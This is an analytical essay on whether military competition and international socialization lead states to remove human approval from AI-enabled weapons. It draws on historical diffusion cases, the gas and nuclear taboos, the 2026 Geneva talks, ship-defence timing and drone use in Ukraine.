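The general staff, the submarine and the armed drone show how long it took to get from first use to wide adoption, though the dates depend on what counts as either. Prussia had a general staff long before 1866, but that year it first won a major war under Moltke's system. The American navy's *Holland* of 1900 was the first modern submarine, and Ding and Dafoe note that all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) lists 26 countries that had large, reusable armed drones by May 2022, though four of them may not have had any in working order.

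| Practice | First use | Wide adoption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussian-style general staff | 1866, war against Austria | First decade of the 1900s, when Britain and the United States had one | About 40 years |
| Modern submarine | 1900, US Navy | 1913, all leading navies | 13 years |
| Armed drones | 2001, US forces in Afghanistan | 2022, 26 countries | 21 years |

The table's figures are not strictly comparable. The submarine took 13 years to reach the eight or so leading navies. Armed drones took about 15 years to reach a similar number of countries, but these were not all leading powers. Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* counted at least ten in February 2016, including Iraq and Pakistan. The general staff also spread faster among Prussia's immediate rivals than the table suggests. France started copying it soon after losing to Prussia, and Chile did so within about 15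 years.

Drones then spread faster. A broader count by Schwartz, Chin and Bartos found 16 states using drones in 2018 and 40 in 2023. Sellers drove much of the increase. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have obtained their first armed drones from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK's list *States operating armed MALE drones* (updated November 2026). *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that countries obtained drones not only because of security threats. The number of new owners therefore overstates how many states were copying a feared rival, and some may have bought drones for prestige.

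Still, imitation is much faster than elimination, taking one to four decades in these cases rather than centuries. The looser form of the fourth premise is therefore plausible as far as speed is concerned. But delays this long do not support the fifth premise, that change comes too fast for governments to agree to act differently. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear weapons, and armed drones took about as long to reach 26 countries.

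### How quickly armed forces are adopting AI

AI may spread faster than any of the three. In 2018, Horowitz found no use of AI that had yet changed how a military fights. Eight years later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* calls the wars in Ukraine and Iran the first AI wars, and predicts that even minor powers will field cheap precision weapons in large numbers. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, reports that states are moving towards more autonomous weapons that use AI.

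The American target of putting the newest commercial models into military use within 30 days of release would make the first step almost immediate. But the target is for access, and the US Navy's experience with radio shows that having access to a technology can be far from using it. None of this evidence gives an adoption rate to compare with the table. Analysts can count submarines in a harbour and often photograph armed drones on a runway, but to count the armies that let AI fire without approval, they would need to know how each army uses its software.

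### What a rival can see

Governments also find it very hard to see how much control a rival leaves to humans. This is a central gap in the argument that states imitate one another, because a state can copy only what it sees or thinks it sees. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a distant pilot flies. A version that flew and fired by itself would look the same from outside, because only its software would differ.

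Analysts struggle to judge even those features that depend on a weapon's shape. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, explains that nobody can tell how visible an aircraft is to radar by looking at it, though obvious design mistakes can be spotted. Its sensors and software are even harder to assess. States also choose what to display. Sirrs, in *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter*, notes that China revealed two stealth fighters shortly before visits by American defence secretaries, while US officials admitted they knew little about the aircraft. A government might similarly exaggerate the automation of its forces to frighten an enemy, or the extent of human control to reassure its own voters.

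A weapon's behaviour in battle is some evidence of whether a human controls it. If a drone keeps attacking after jamming has cut its radio link, no operator is approving its shots at that moment. But an officer may have chosen the target before launch, which would still count as having a human in the loop under the American definition. Very fast fire also suggests that no operator is approving each shot, but again an officer may have chosen the targets beforehand.

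The two rivals on the strait can show how little a clash might reveal. Suppose now that Estmark does not know whether Norland has dropped its approval rule, and puts the chance at 50%. If Norland has dropped it, its drones will fire within two seconds in nine clashes out of ten. If Norland has kept a human in the loop by having officers approve groups of targets in advance, its drones will fire that fast in six clashes out of ten. After one clash with fast fire, Estmark should put the chance at:

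(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

One clash raises the estimated probability that Norland has removed human approval only from 50% to 60%. Five such clashes in a row would raise it to 88%, but a frightened cabinet in Estmark may drop its own approval rule after the first. If Norland had in fact kept officers in charge, Estmark will have copied a practice that its rival does not have. Norland's analysts will then see Estmark's drones firing faster and may draw the same conclusion about Estmark. Both states could end up without human approval, although neither gained an advantage by removing it first.

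States have overestimated each other's forces before. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own programmes. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few. Missiles are large enough to photograph, but a similar mistake about a rival's use of AI would be harder to correct, because a photograph can't show whether an officer approved a shot.

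This possibility supports the argument in one way, because human control could disappear even if removing it brought no advantage. It also changes the explanation, since Waltz expects states to copy whichever state does best, and here they would copy what they feared their rivals were doing. Better information could then slow the copying, whereas it would speed up the spread of a practice that did win wars.

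Secrecy can also prevent imitation. If Norland quietly dropped human approval and started winning, Estmark might copy something else, such as Norland's radar. The Prussian general staff was also hard to understand from outside, but Chile hired German officers to teach it. Germany was far away and had no reason to fear the Chilean army, whereas Norland will not send instructors to its rival Estmark.

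The arms trade is the nearest modern equivalent to those instructors. A country that buys an autonomous drone also gets the manufacturer's rules for when the drone needs permission to fire. If Turkey, China or the United States sold weapons that fired without approval by default, dozens of armed forces could adopt the practice within a few years, including some that had no dangerous rival and didn't know clearly what their neighbours were doing.

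## How status and shared rules shape automation

Some countries buy armed drones or announce grand AI projects even though they have no dangerous rival, so fear of losing a war cannot be their reason. Socialization, the pressure to do what other states treat as normal, may explain their choices better. It can spread automation among states that gain little from it, and it can also lead states to give up weapons they could have used.

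### Three routes to similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same line of work become so alike. They argued that early adopters of a practice usually want to perform better, but that once it is common, others adopt it largely to look legitimate. They described three ways that organisations come to resemble each other.

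The first is coercion, in which an organisation changes because others it depends on demand it. For example, countries that want to join the European Union must adopt its laws, including the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems but does not apply to military ones. A candidate country will write the oversight requirement into its own law even if its ministers have never considered whether it is needed.

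The second route is imitation under uncertainty, in which an organisation that cannot tell what works copies one that looks successful. DiMaggio and Powell's example is Japan, whose government in the late nineteenth century modelled its courts, police and army on those of France and its navy and postal service on Britain's. After Prussia defeated France, Japan remodelled its army on Prussia's. This route overlaps with the imitation that Waltz described, but here the copier may not know whether the practice caused the success.

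Professional norms are the third route. People with the same training tend to consider the same things proper, wherever they work. Military lawyers in Canberra and Ottawa studied much the same law of war, so they are likely to ask the same questions about an autonomous weapon. Consultants who advise one government on its AI strategy may sell a similar strategy to the next.

Each of these routes can push states towards automation or towards human control, depending on what the most admired and most powerful states treat as normal. Countries applying to join the EU, for example, will adopt human oversight because the EU requires it, but they would adopt the opposite rule just as readily if the EU required that.

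### Growing alike without a threat

John Meyer and three colleagues applied this reasoning to whole countries in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997). They imagined explorers finding an unknown society on a remote island, and predicted that within a few years it would have a government with the usual ministries, a census, schools with a standard curriculum and a seat at the United Nations, even if nobody had threatened to conquer it. Real countries with very different incomes and histories had adopted all of these. Meyer and his colleagues attributed this to worldwide ideas about what a proper state does, which international organisations and experts spread.

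The political scientist Martha Finnemore studied one such practice, the government office for science policy. Few countries had one in the mid-1950s, but nearly 90 did by 1975. Finnemore found that countries differed enormously in their numbers of scientists, their wealth and their military spending when they set up the office. If they had created these offices because they needed them, they should have done so at a similar stage, perhaps once they had enough scientists to coordinate or faced enough military threats. UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, had been urging its members to set one up and sending advisers to help.

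This is good evidence that states grow alike even when nothing threatens their survival. It doesn't rule out material motives, because a poor government may create an office to please the donors who pay for its schools. Meyer and his colleagues also found that governments often adopt a practice formally but neglect its substance. For example, many constitutions guarantee rights that the police ignore.

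### Fighter jets as marks of statehood

Weapons are a harder test, since armies presumably buy them to fight. In *Status, Norms, and the Proliferation of Conventional Weapons* (1996), Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman suggested that developing countries bought some weapons because modern states were supposed to have them, the same reason they founded national airlines.

To test this, Eyre and Suchman compared developing countries' holdings of weapons that differ in symbolic value. A supersonic fighter, for example, is a far more impressive sign of modern statehood than an armoured personnel carrier. If countries bought weapons only for military needs, symbolic value should not affect which countries owned them. If status mattered, the countries most involved in international organisations should own more of the symbolic weapons in particular. The statistical analysis supported the prediction about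 status, as membership in international organisations was more clearly linked to holdings of supersonic aircraft than to holdings of less symbolic equipment.

Eyre and Suchman considered their results preliminary, and the link has other possible explanations. Countries that joined many organisations may also have had more dealings with the superpowers, which sold or gave fighters to their friends. Fighters are also useful, so a country can want them for both their usefulness and their status. The study makes it plausible that status affects what armies buy, but it does not show how much.

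### AI strategies in countries without armies

National AI strategies have spread much as science offices did. Canada published one in 2017, and dozens of countries followed. Among them were Mauritius in 2018, Iceland in 2021 and Costa Rica in 2024, none of which has a standing army. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017. In September 2025 Albania, whose NATO membership protects it from invasion, went further and named a piece of software, Diella, as a minister to oversee public contracts.

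Military competition explains little of this. Prestige is one possible explanation, but governments also expect AI to make their economies richer, and some had specific needs. Iceland, for example, worked with OpenAI to make its models better at Icelandic, which has too few speakers to be a priority for companies. Albania has serious corruption in public contracts and wants to join the EU, which expects progress on this.

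Four patterns would suggest that governments adopt AI for prestige rather than advantage. They would adopt it after international summits or invitations to join an organisation, and the timing would have little to do with a rival's success or a fall in the technology's price. They would spend heavily on the launch and little on data, maintenance and training. They would choose projects that foreigners can see over less visible ones that save more money. They would also continue a project after their own evaluators found that it did not work, or never evaluate it at all. A researcher could check all four with published budgets and dates, but would need to compare countries of similar wealth, because rich countries both attend more summits and buy more software.

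Diella, Albania's virtual minister, partly fits this description, since it attracted worldwide attention but had fewer legal powers than its title suggested. Albania's president made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for creating and running it, so a person remained answerable for what it did. Prestige may therefore spread the appearance of automated government faster than actual automation. That would delay any real loss of human control in Albania, but foreign governments might mistake the appearance for actual automation and automate their own decisions in response.

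### Why armies mostly stopped using gas

Socialization can also turn states against a weapon. The rules against chemical weapons began in 1899, when states meeting at The Hague promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The promise did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, its enemies responded with gas of their own, and gas killed about 90,000 people by 1918. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of chemical weapons, though many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them.

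In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas and did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint, but it explains the American decision at Iwo Jima less well. In 1945 Japanese troops were defending the island from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been effective, and Japan could do little to retaliate. American planners proposed using gas, but President Roosevelt refused. Nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island. The Geneva Protocol did not bind the United States, which ratified it only in 1975.

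Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that governments had come to regard gas as a test of civilised conduct, and that each war without it made its use seem more abnormal. Jeffrey Legro gives a less moral reason in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), arguing that most armies disliked gas because it did not fit how they had trained to fight, so few generals pressed for it. This is close to DiMaggio and Powell's third route, with a professional preference restraining armies as a rule would.

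States broke the ban against victims who could not retaliate with chemical weapons. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, added inspectors and a duty to destroy stocks. It has 193 members, and the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin and chlorine again afterwards.

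### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear-armed states have no shared promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China has pledged since 1964 never to do so. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982, which Russia dropped in 1993, and the United States has always refused to make one. Yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.

Deterrence cannot explain all of this either, because nuclear states have fought many wars against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, and still did not use their own. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) examines American decisions in several of these wars. In 1953, during the Korean War, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that a taboo surrounded atomic weapons and wanted to break it down. His complaint is better evidence of the taboo's influence than praise from a supporter would be, because he saw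 it as an obstacle to a policy he favoured. American leaders also had practical reasons to hold back, since suitable targets were scarce, allies objected, and the Soviet Union might have entered the war.

Public support for the norm against using nuclear weapons is weaker than the long record of non-use suggests. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an imagined terrorist laboratory building a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, rising to about half when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

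### Whether states give up only what they do not need

Realists conclude from such results that states renounce only what is of little use to them. Gas was awkward to use, and trained troops could protect themselves from it. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, which no army depended on. Most countries gave up landmines under the 1997 treaty even though mines are cheap and useful, which seemed to contradict the realists, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the treaty, probably more because their views about Russia had changed than because their views about civilians had.

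The realist conclusion is too strong, because at Iwo Jima and in Korea American leaders gave up options that some advisers considered useful. A more defensible version is that shared rules can outweigh a moderate advantage, but seldom a large one in a war for survival. Rules on human control may therefore hold if waiting for approval slows an army slightly, but fail if the delay makes it lose battles.

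These rules also have a problem that the bans on gas and nuclear weapons do not. Nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, and inspectors can find traces of sarin in soil and blood, but a drone that fires without approval can look exactly like one that waits for it. This matters because the fear of being caught helps to sustain a rule. A state that thinks only of its own advantage will keep the rule if

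*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that others detect a violation, *L* is what their response would cost it, and *G* is what it gains by cheating. Suppose dropping human approval is worth 10 and the response would cost 50. The state will then obey if it expects a detection rate above 20%. A ban on gas clears that bar easily. A rule requiring human approval might not, even with the same gains and penalties.

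Negotiators could choose rules that are easier to check. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting how long and over what area other such weapons may operate. Outside observers could sometimes tell from wreckage and victims whether an army had broken these rules.

### The Geneva talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on particular arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. Even if each state had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28%.

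In September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The day before, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had reported that diplomats doubted there would be any agreement. Campaigners thought the members had made too many concessions to agree on the text.

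The review conference in November was supposed to lead to negotiations on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed talks on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). None of the seven is a leading military power or expects an invasion. When the conference opened, the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting binding controls (Foulkes, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026).

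Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account is detailed. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening all the important words had alternatives beside them, including "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. The majority then gave up the word "protocol", which removed any promise that the result would be binding.

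At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), they have two years to suggest regulations, which may be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could be seen as either encouraging or disappointing.

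The conference committed 128 states to keep talking but did not require any state to limit any weapon. The talks follow a procedure that lets Russia or the United States reject the result.

### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have supported resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted one by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. According to the United Nations, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. A year later, the vote on the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States joined the opponents.

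The 2025 resolution called on the Geneva talks to finish drafting the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which covers the earlier committee vote. The following year's resolution had the support of 163 states in October 2026, according to the title of the campaign's report, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are recommendations, so a government that votes for one can still legally build autonomous weapons.

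Opposition is stronger on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed in committee by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The final vote was 118 to 9. The United Nations listed France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents, and the United States also voted against the resolution.

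### American policy and the statement with China

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon rule that calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, binds only the US military. Its main practical requirement is that senior civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review and approve an autonomous weapon before the department starts to develop it, and again before it is fielded. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

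The department wrote the directive and can rewrite it, although Congress has required it to report changes. The board that Hegseth's memorandum created can also waive the directive's requirements, because they are not statutory.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is political, with no inspections or penalties, and Biden has since left office. It covers the decision to launch but not the systems that warn of an attack or recommend targets. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, was not part of it. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022.

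| Rule | Who is bound | To what | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva outcome, November 2026 | 128 states | Two more years of talks | Russia and the United States opposed a mandate for binding rules |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nobody legally | A recommendation to finish drafting an instrument | 6 states against, including Russia and the United States |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US military | Appropriate human judgment and senior review, with a waiver | Not open to other states |
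| US-Chinese statement, November 2024 | Nobody legally; the two governments politically | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Russia took no part |

### Whether the rules change conduct

As they stand, these rules mostly describe what governments would do anyway. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any wish to let software decide on nuclear war, so they gave up little by promising not to. Most of the states that most want a treaty would not have built the weapons soon anyway. Socialization here seems to work best where military competition is weakest, which limits how much it can restrain the states that are competing.

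The directive probably changes some conduct, because an official who must approve a weapon has a reason to ask how it was tested. The size of the effect is hard to judge, since the Pentagon does not publish the results of its reviews.

Governments act as if the wording of shared rules matters. Russia's diplomats argued over the word "negotiate" until half past three in the morning, which they probably wouldn't have done if they expected to ignore the outcome without consequences. France and the United States voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command although they had already promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. They may have objected less to human control than to giving other states a say in it.

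Treaty supporters could now leave the Geneva talks, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s after the same convention produced only weak rules. The states that wanted a ban wrote their own treaty without the great powers. The United States did not join, yet it hardly used antipersonnel mines for about three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But in late 2024 it supplied them to Ukraine, which was losing ground to Russia.

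## Whether keeping humans in control loses wars

States tend to keep shared rules only while the rules put them at little disadvantage, so whether rules on human control last depends on how much an army loses by waiting for a person to decide. For armed forces, the second and third premises, that delegating decisions to AI brings strength and that keeping humans in control gives up much of it, rest mainly on AI's speed.

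### The speed argument in ship defence

If a human decision takes longer than the time available to respond, the side that waits for it loses the exchange, however good the decision would have been. Ship defence is the clearest case. Let *D* be the distance at which a ship detects an incoming missile, *v* the missile's speed, and *r* the closest distance at which the crew can afford to stop it. Let *m* be the time the ship's machinery needs to track the missile, aim and hit it. The time left for a person to decide is then:

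*h* = (*D* − *r*) ÷ *v* − *m*

The American destroyer USS Gravely came close to this limit in the Red Sea in January 2024, when the Houthi movement in Yemen fired a cruise missile at it. Tollast (2024) reported in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* that the ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot targets by itself, destroyed the missile about 1.6 km away. Houthi cruise missiles are thought to fly at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres a second, so this one was about five seconds from hitting the ship.

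How long the crew have to decide depends heavily on when they notice the missile. Suppose they detect it at 25 km, roughly where a destroyer's radar can first see a missile flying just above the waves, and need 30 seconds to launch an interceptor and hit it. If the missile flies at 306 metres per second and they must stop it at least 1.6 km away, they have (25,000 − 1,600) ÷ 306 − 30, or about 46 seconds, to decide. If they notice it only at 5 km and use a gun that needs 5 seconds, they have 6 seconds. At 3.5 km they have just over one second, which is too little time for an officer to give the order, though a gun already set to fire by itself would still save the ship.

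Crews had more time than that against most Houthi missiles. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes a report that American destroyers had stopped earlier ones at eight miles or more, about 42 seconds away at the same speed. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet, said in a CBS interview relayed by The Palestine Chronicle that a missile took about 75 seconds from launch to impact, and that a captain had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot. It is also unclear whether a slow decision let the missile get so close to the Gravely. The official who confirmed the incident in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) declined to explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped it.

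Navies accepted the speed argument for this task long ago. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes these guns as designed to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. The captain can still switch such a gun back to manual. By 2015 at least 30 countries had automated defences for ships, bases or vehicles, according to *Future of Warfare* (2015), US Senate testimony from CNAS, a Washington research institute.

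A rule requiring human approval can make an exception for such cases. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal exempts time-critical defence and lets operational commanders waive the rule. It is harder to say how many military decisions must be made as quickly as those in the last five kilometres of a missile's flight.

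### Decisions that take longer than seconds

Few military decisions have to be made within seconds. The times in the table are rough, but they differ by so much that the exact figures hardly matter.

| Decision | Time usually available | What a slower human decision costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a missile near a ship | Seconds | The ship, unless someone approved automatic fire beforehand |
| Attack a vehicle or building | Minutes to days | Sometimes the target, if it moves |
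| Plan a campaign | Hours to weeks | Some tempo, or extra staff to keep up |
| Go to war | Days to months | Usually little, except under nuclear attack |

Commanders planning a campaign often have enough time for any single decision but too many decisions to check. Suppose a headquarters wants to attack 1,000 targets in a day and an officer needs half an hour to check each one. That is 500 hours of work, which 63 officers could do in one eight-hour shift each. Adding staff solves this problem, though it would not help a ship that has one second left to respond.

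Delegating work to AI can greatly reduce the staff a headquarters needs without removing people from the decision. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco (2024) studied a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. People still approved targets, but the corps needed only about 20 staff to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's most efficient targeting operation, which had more than 2,000.

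Speed can still decide a campaign. In May 1940 German divisions crossed the Meuse and reached the Channel faster than French headquarters could issue orders to stop them. The Germans gained much of this speed by delegating decisions to human officers, who had radios and the freedom to act without asking permission.

How much human approval disadvantages an army depends on how fast the other steps become. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to plan an operation from 24 hours to 2, and a commander takes an hour to review the plan. An army that keeps the review needs 3 hours, so it still gains 21 of the 22 hours saved. If AI later produces the plan in 5 minutes, that army needs 65 minutes, while a rival that skips the review needs 5. The third premise therefore becomes more plausible as AI improves. But aircraft would still take hours to reach distant targets, and ammunition would take days to reach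 the front, so finishing the plan an hour sooner may not bring the attack forward by an hour.

The decision to go to war is rarely urgent in this sense. The project behind Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) studied how states might use AI in that decision. A government may want AI's forecasts of how an enemy will react, but it seldom loses a war because its cabinet took another day to decide. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview, the former Pentagon official Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about leaders who know little about AI and trust its advice too much. If that happened, leaders would lose control because they were overconfident in AI, even though no enemy was forcing them to hurry.

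### What drones do without a pilot in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best recent test of delegation in battle. Both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, but people piloted most of them. The increase therefore shows how quickly the two armies armed themselves but little about human control, although *The Tragedy of Productivity* presents it as proof that competition overrides restraint. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces in 2024 to organise its drone units.

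Jamming is the main reason to replace the pilot near the end of a flight. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the enemy can drown out the signal as the drone approaches. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Even so, drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

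Guidance software can complete a drone's attack after the pilot's signal fails. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows its image and steers the drone into it. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian weapons can do this over the last kilometre, and may carry a library of the kinds of target they are allowed to hit.

Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of about seven. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and Ukrainian developers have reasons to be optimistic. But even half the reported improvement would triple a unit's hits from the same number of drones.

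This is strong evidence that delegation makes an army more effective, but weaker evidence that keeping humans in control loses that advantage. Usually the pilot chooses the target before the software takes over, and gives up only the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds. An army could require a person to choose each target and keep nearly all of the benefit, but if it required a live video link until impact, it would lose most of the benefit wherever the enemy was jamming.

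Both armies now also fly many drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and cannot be jammed, so the pilot stays in control. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission. Still, jamming led both armies to adopt a solution that preserved human control as well as one that reduced it.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published how often such drones hit anything or how often they hit the wrong thing, so nobody outside the two armies can tell whether they do better than drones whose pilots choose the targets.

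People still decide where most drones go, what they may attack and when. Software may handle only a small part of an operation, as in Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Ukrainian agents spent about 18 months preparing the raid and smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries. Pilots flew the drones remotely. Ukraine's security service said that software took over on some of them when the signal failed, but it was in control only for minutes.

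A long war can push an army to delegate decisions to AI even where speed does not matter, because it runs short of people. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that worn-down states may use AI to replace scarce staff in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. Ukraine has far fewer potential soldiers than Russia, which gives it a reason to delegate in addition to jamming. In their view, the pressure to deploy unsafe AI in wartime depends on whether the performance an army would lose by making its AI safer outweighs its preference for reliable weapons.

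### What the United States and China are buying

American spending on autonomous systems is large but a small part of the defence budget. For the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy, including about $9.4 billion for aircraft. This was a little over 1% of its whole request, which listed autonomy spending separately for the first time. Under another programme, Drone Dominance, the Pentagon plans to spend about $1 billion on hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. The Air Force is also testing two jet-powered drones, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, that are meant to fly alongside piloted fighters.

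Buying autonomous systems quickly has proved difficult. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers. By the deadline the program had delivered hundreds.

China's spending is harder to measure. Its official defence budget for 2025, about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion), does not show how much went to AI. *Harnessed Lightning*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy (2021), used Chinese purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that figure is too old to measure current spending. Chinese military doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports everything from sensors to command. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army displayed uncrewed fighters, submarines and four-legged robots.

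These programmes show that both countries expect delegation to bring military strength. They are much weaker evidence about human control, because a drone that flies itself may still need human permission to fire. Chinese officers also have doubts. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found that defence experts worried about unreliable AI, poor data and vulnerable networks.

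Some governments may automate their militaries to keep power at home, even if no foreign rival is gaining on them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, who might turn their weapons on the regime. With robotic forces, a small group of loyalists could control many weapons from a central command post.

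### Whether cheap prediction makes people more valuable

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to a nearby clinic. Because prediction and judgement are used together, making prediction easier increases the demand for human judgement, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

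Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and people can state the goal clearly in advance, as in supply and administration. Where the goal is clear but data are poor, they expect automated weapons to hit the wrong targets. Where data are plentiful but judgement is difficult, as in much intelligence work, they expect people and machines to work together. They leave strategy and command to people, because these have neither good data nor clear goals. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they apply the same reasoning in more detail and conclude that relying on AI will bring uncertainty, friction inside organisations and lasting controversy.

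The enemy makes the problem harder by adapting. If AI becomes good at recognising tanks, the enemy can hide them, build decoys or attack in some other way. Lindsay (2023) adds that the uncertainty of competition between states has frustrated ambitious military automation since the Cold War. Rivalry, usually seen as favouring automation, also makes it fail, because a capable opponent keeps changing the conditions it was designed for.

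A defender of the speed argument can accept most of this, because human judgement may become more valuable even if no one is present when the weapon fires. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that a machine can apply one human judgement to many cases if people can specify in advance when to act. A captain who sets Phalanx to fire at anything fast, low and approaching has made that kind of judgement. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is strongest in situations that a person could not have foreseen, but the speed argument is about rapid engagements, where theirs is weakest.

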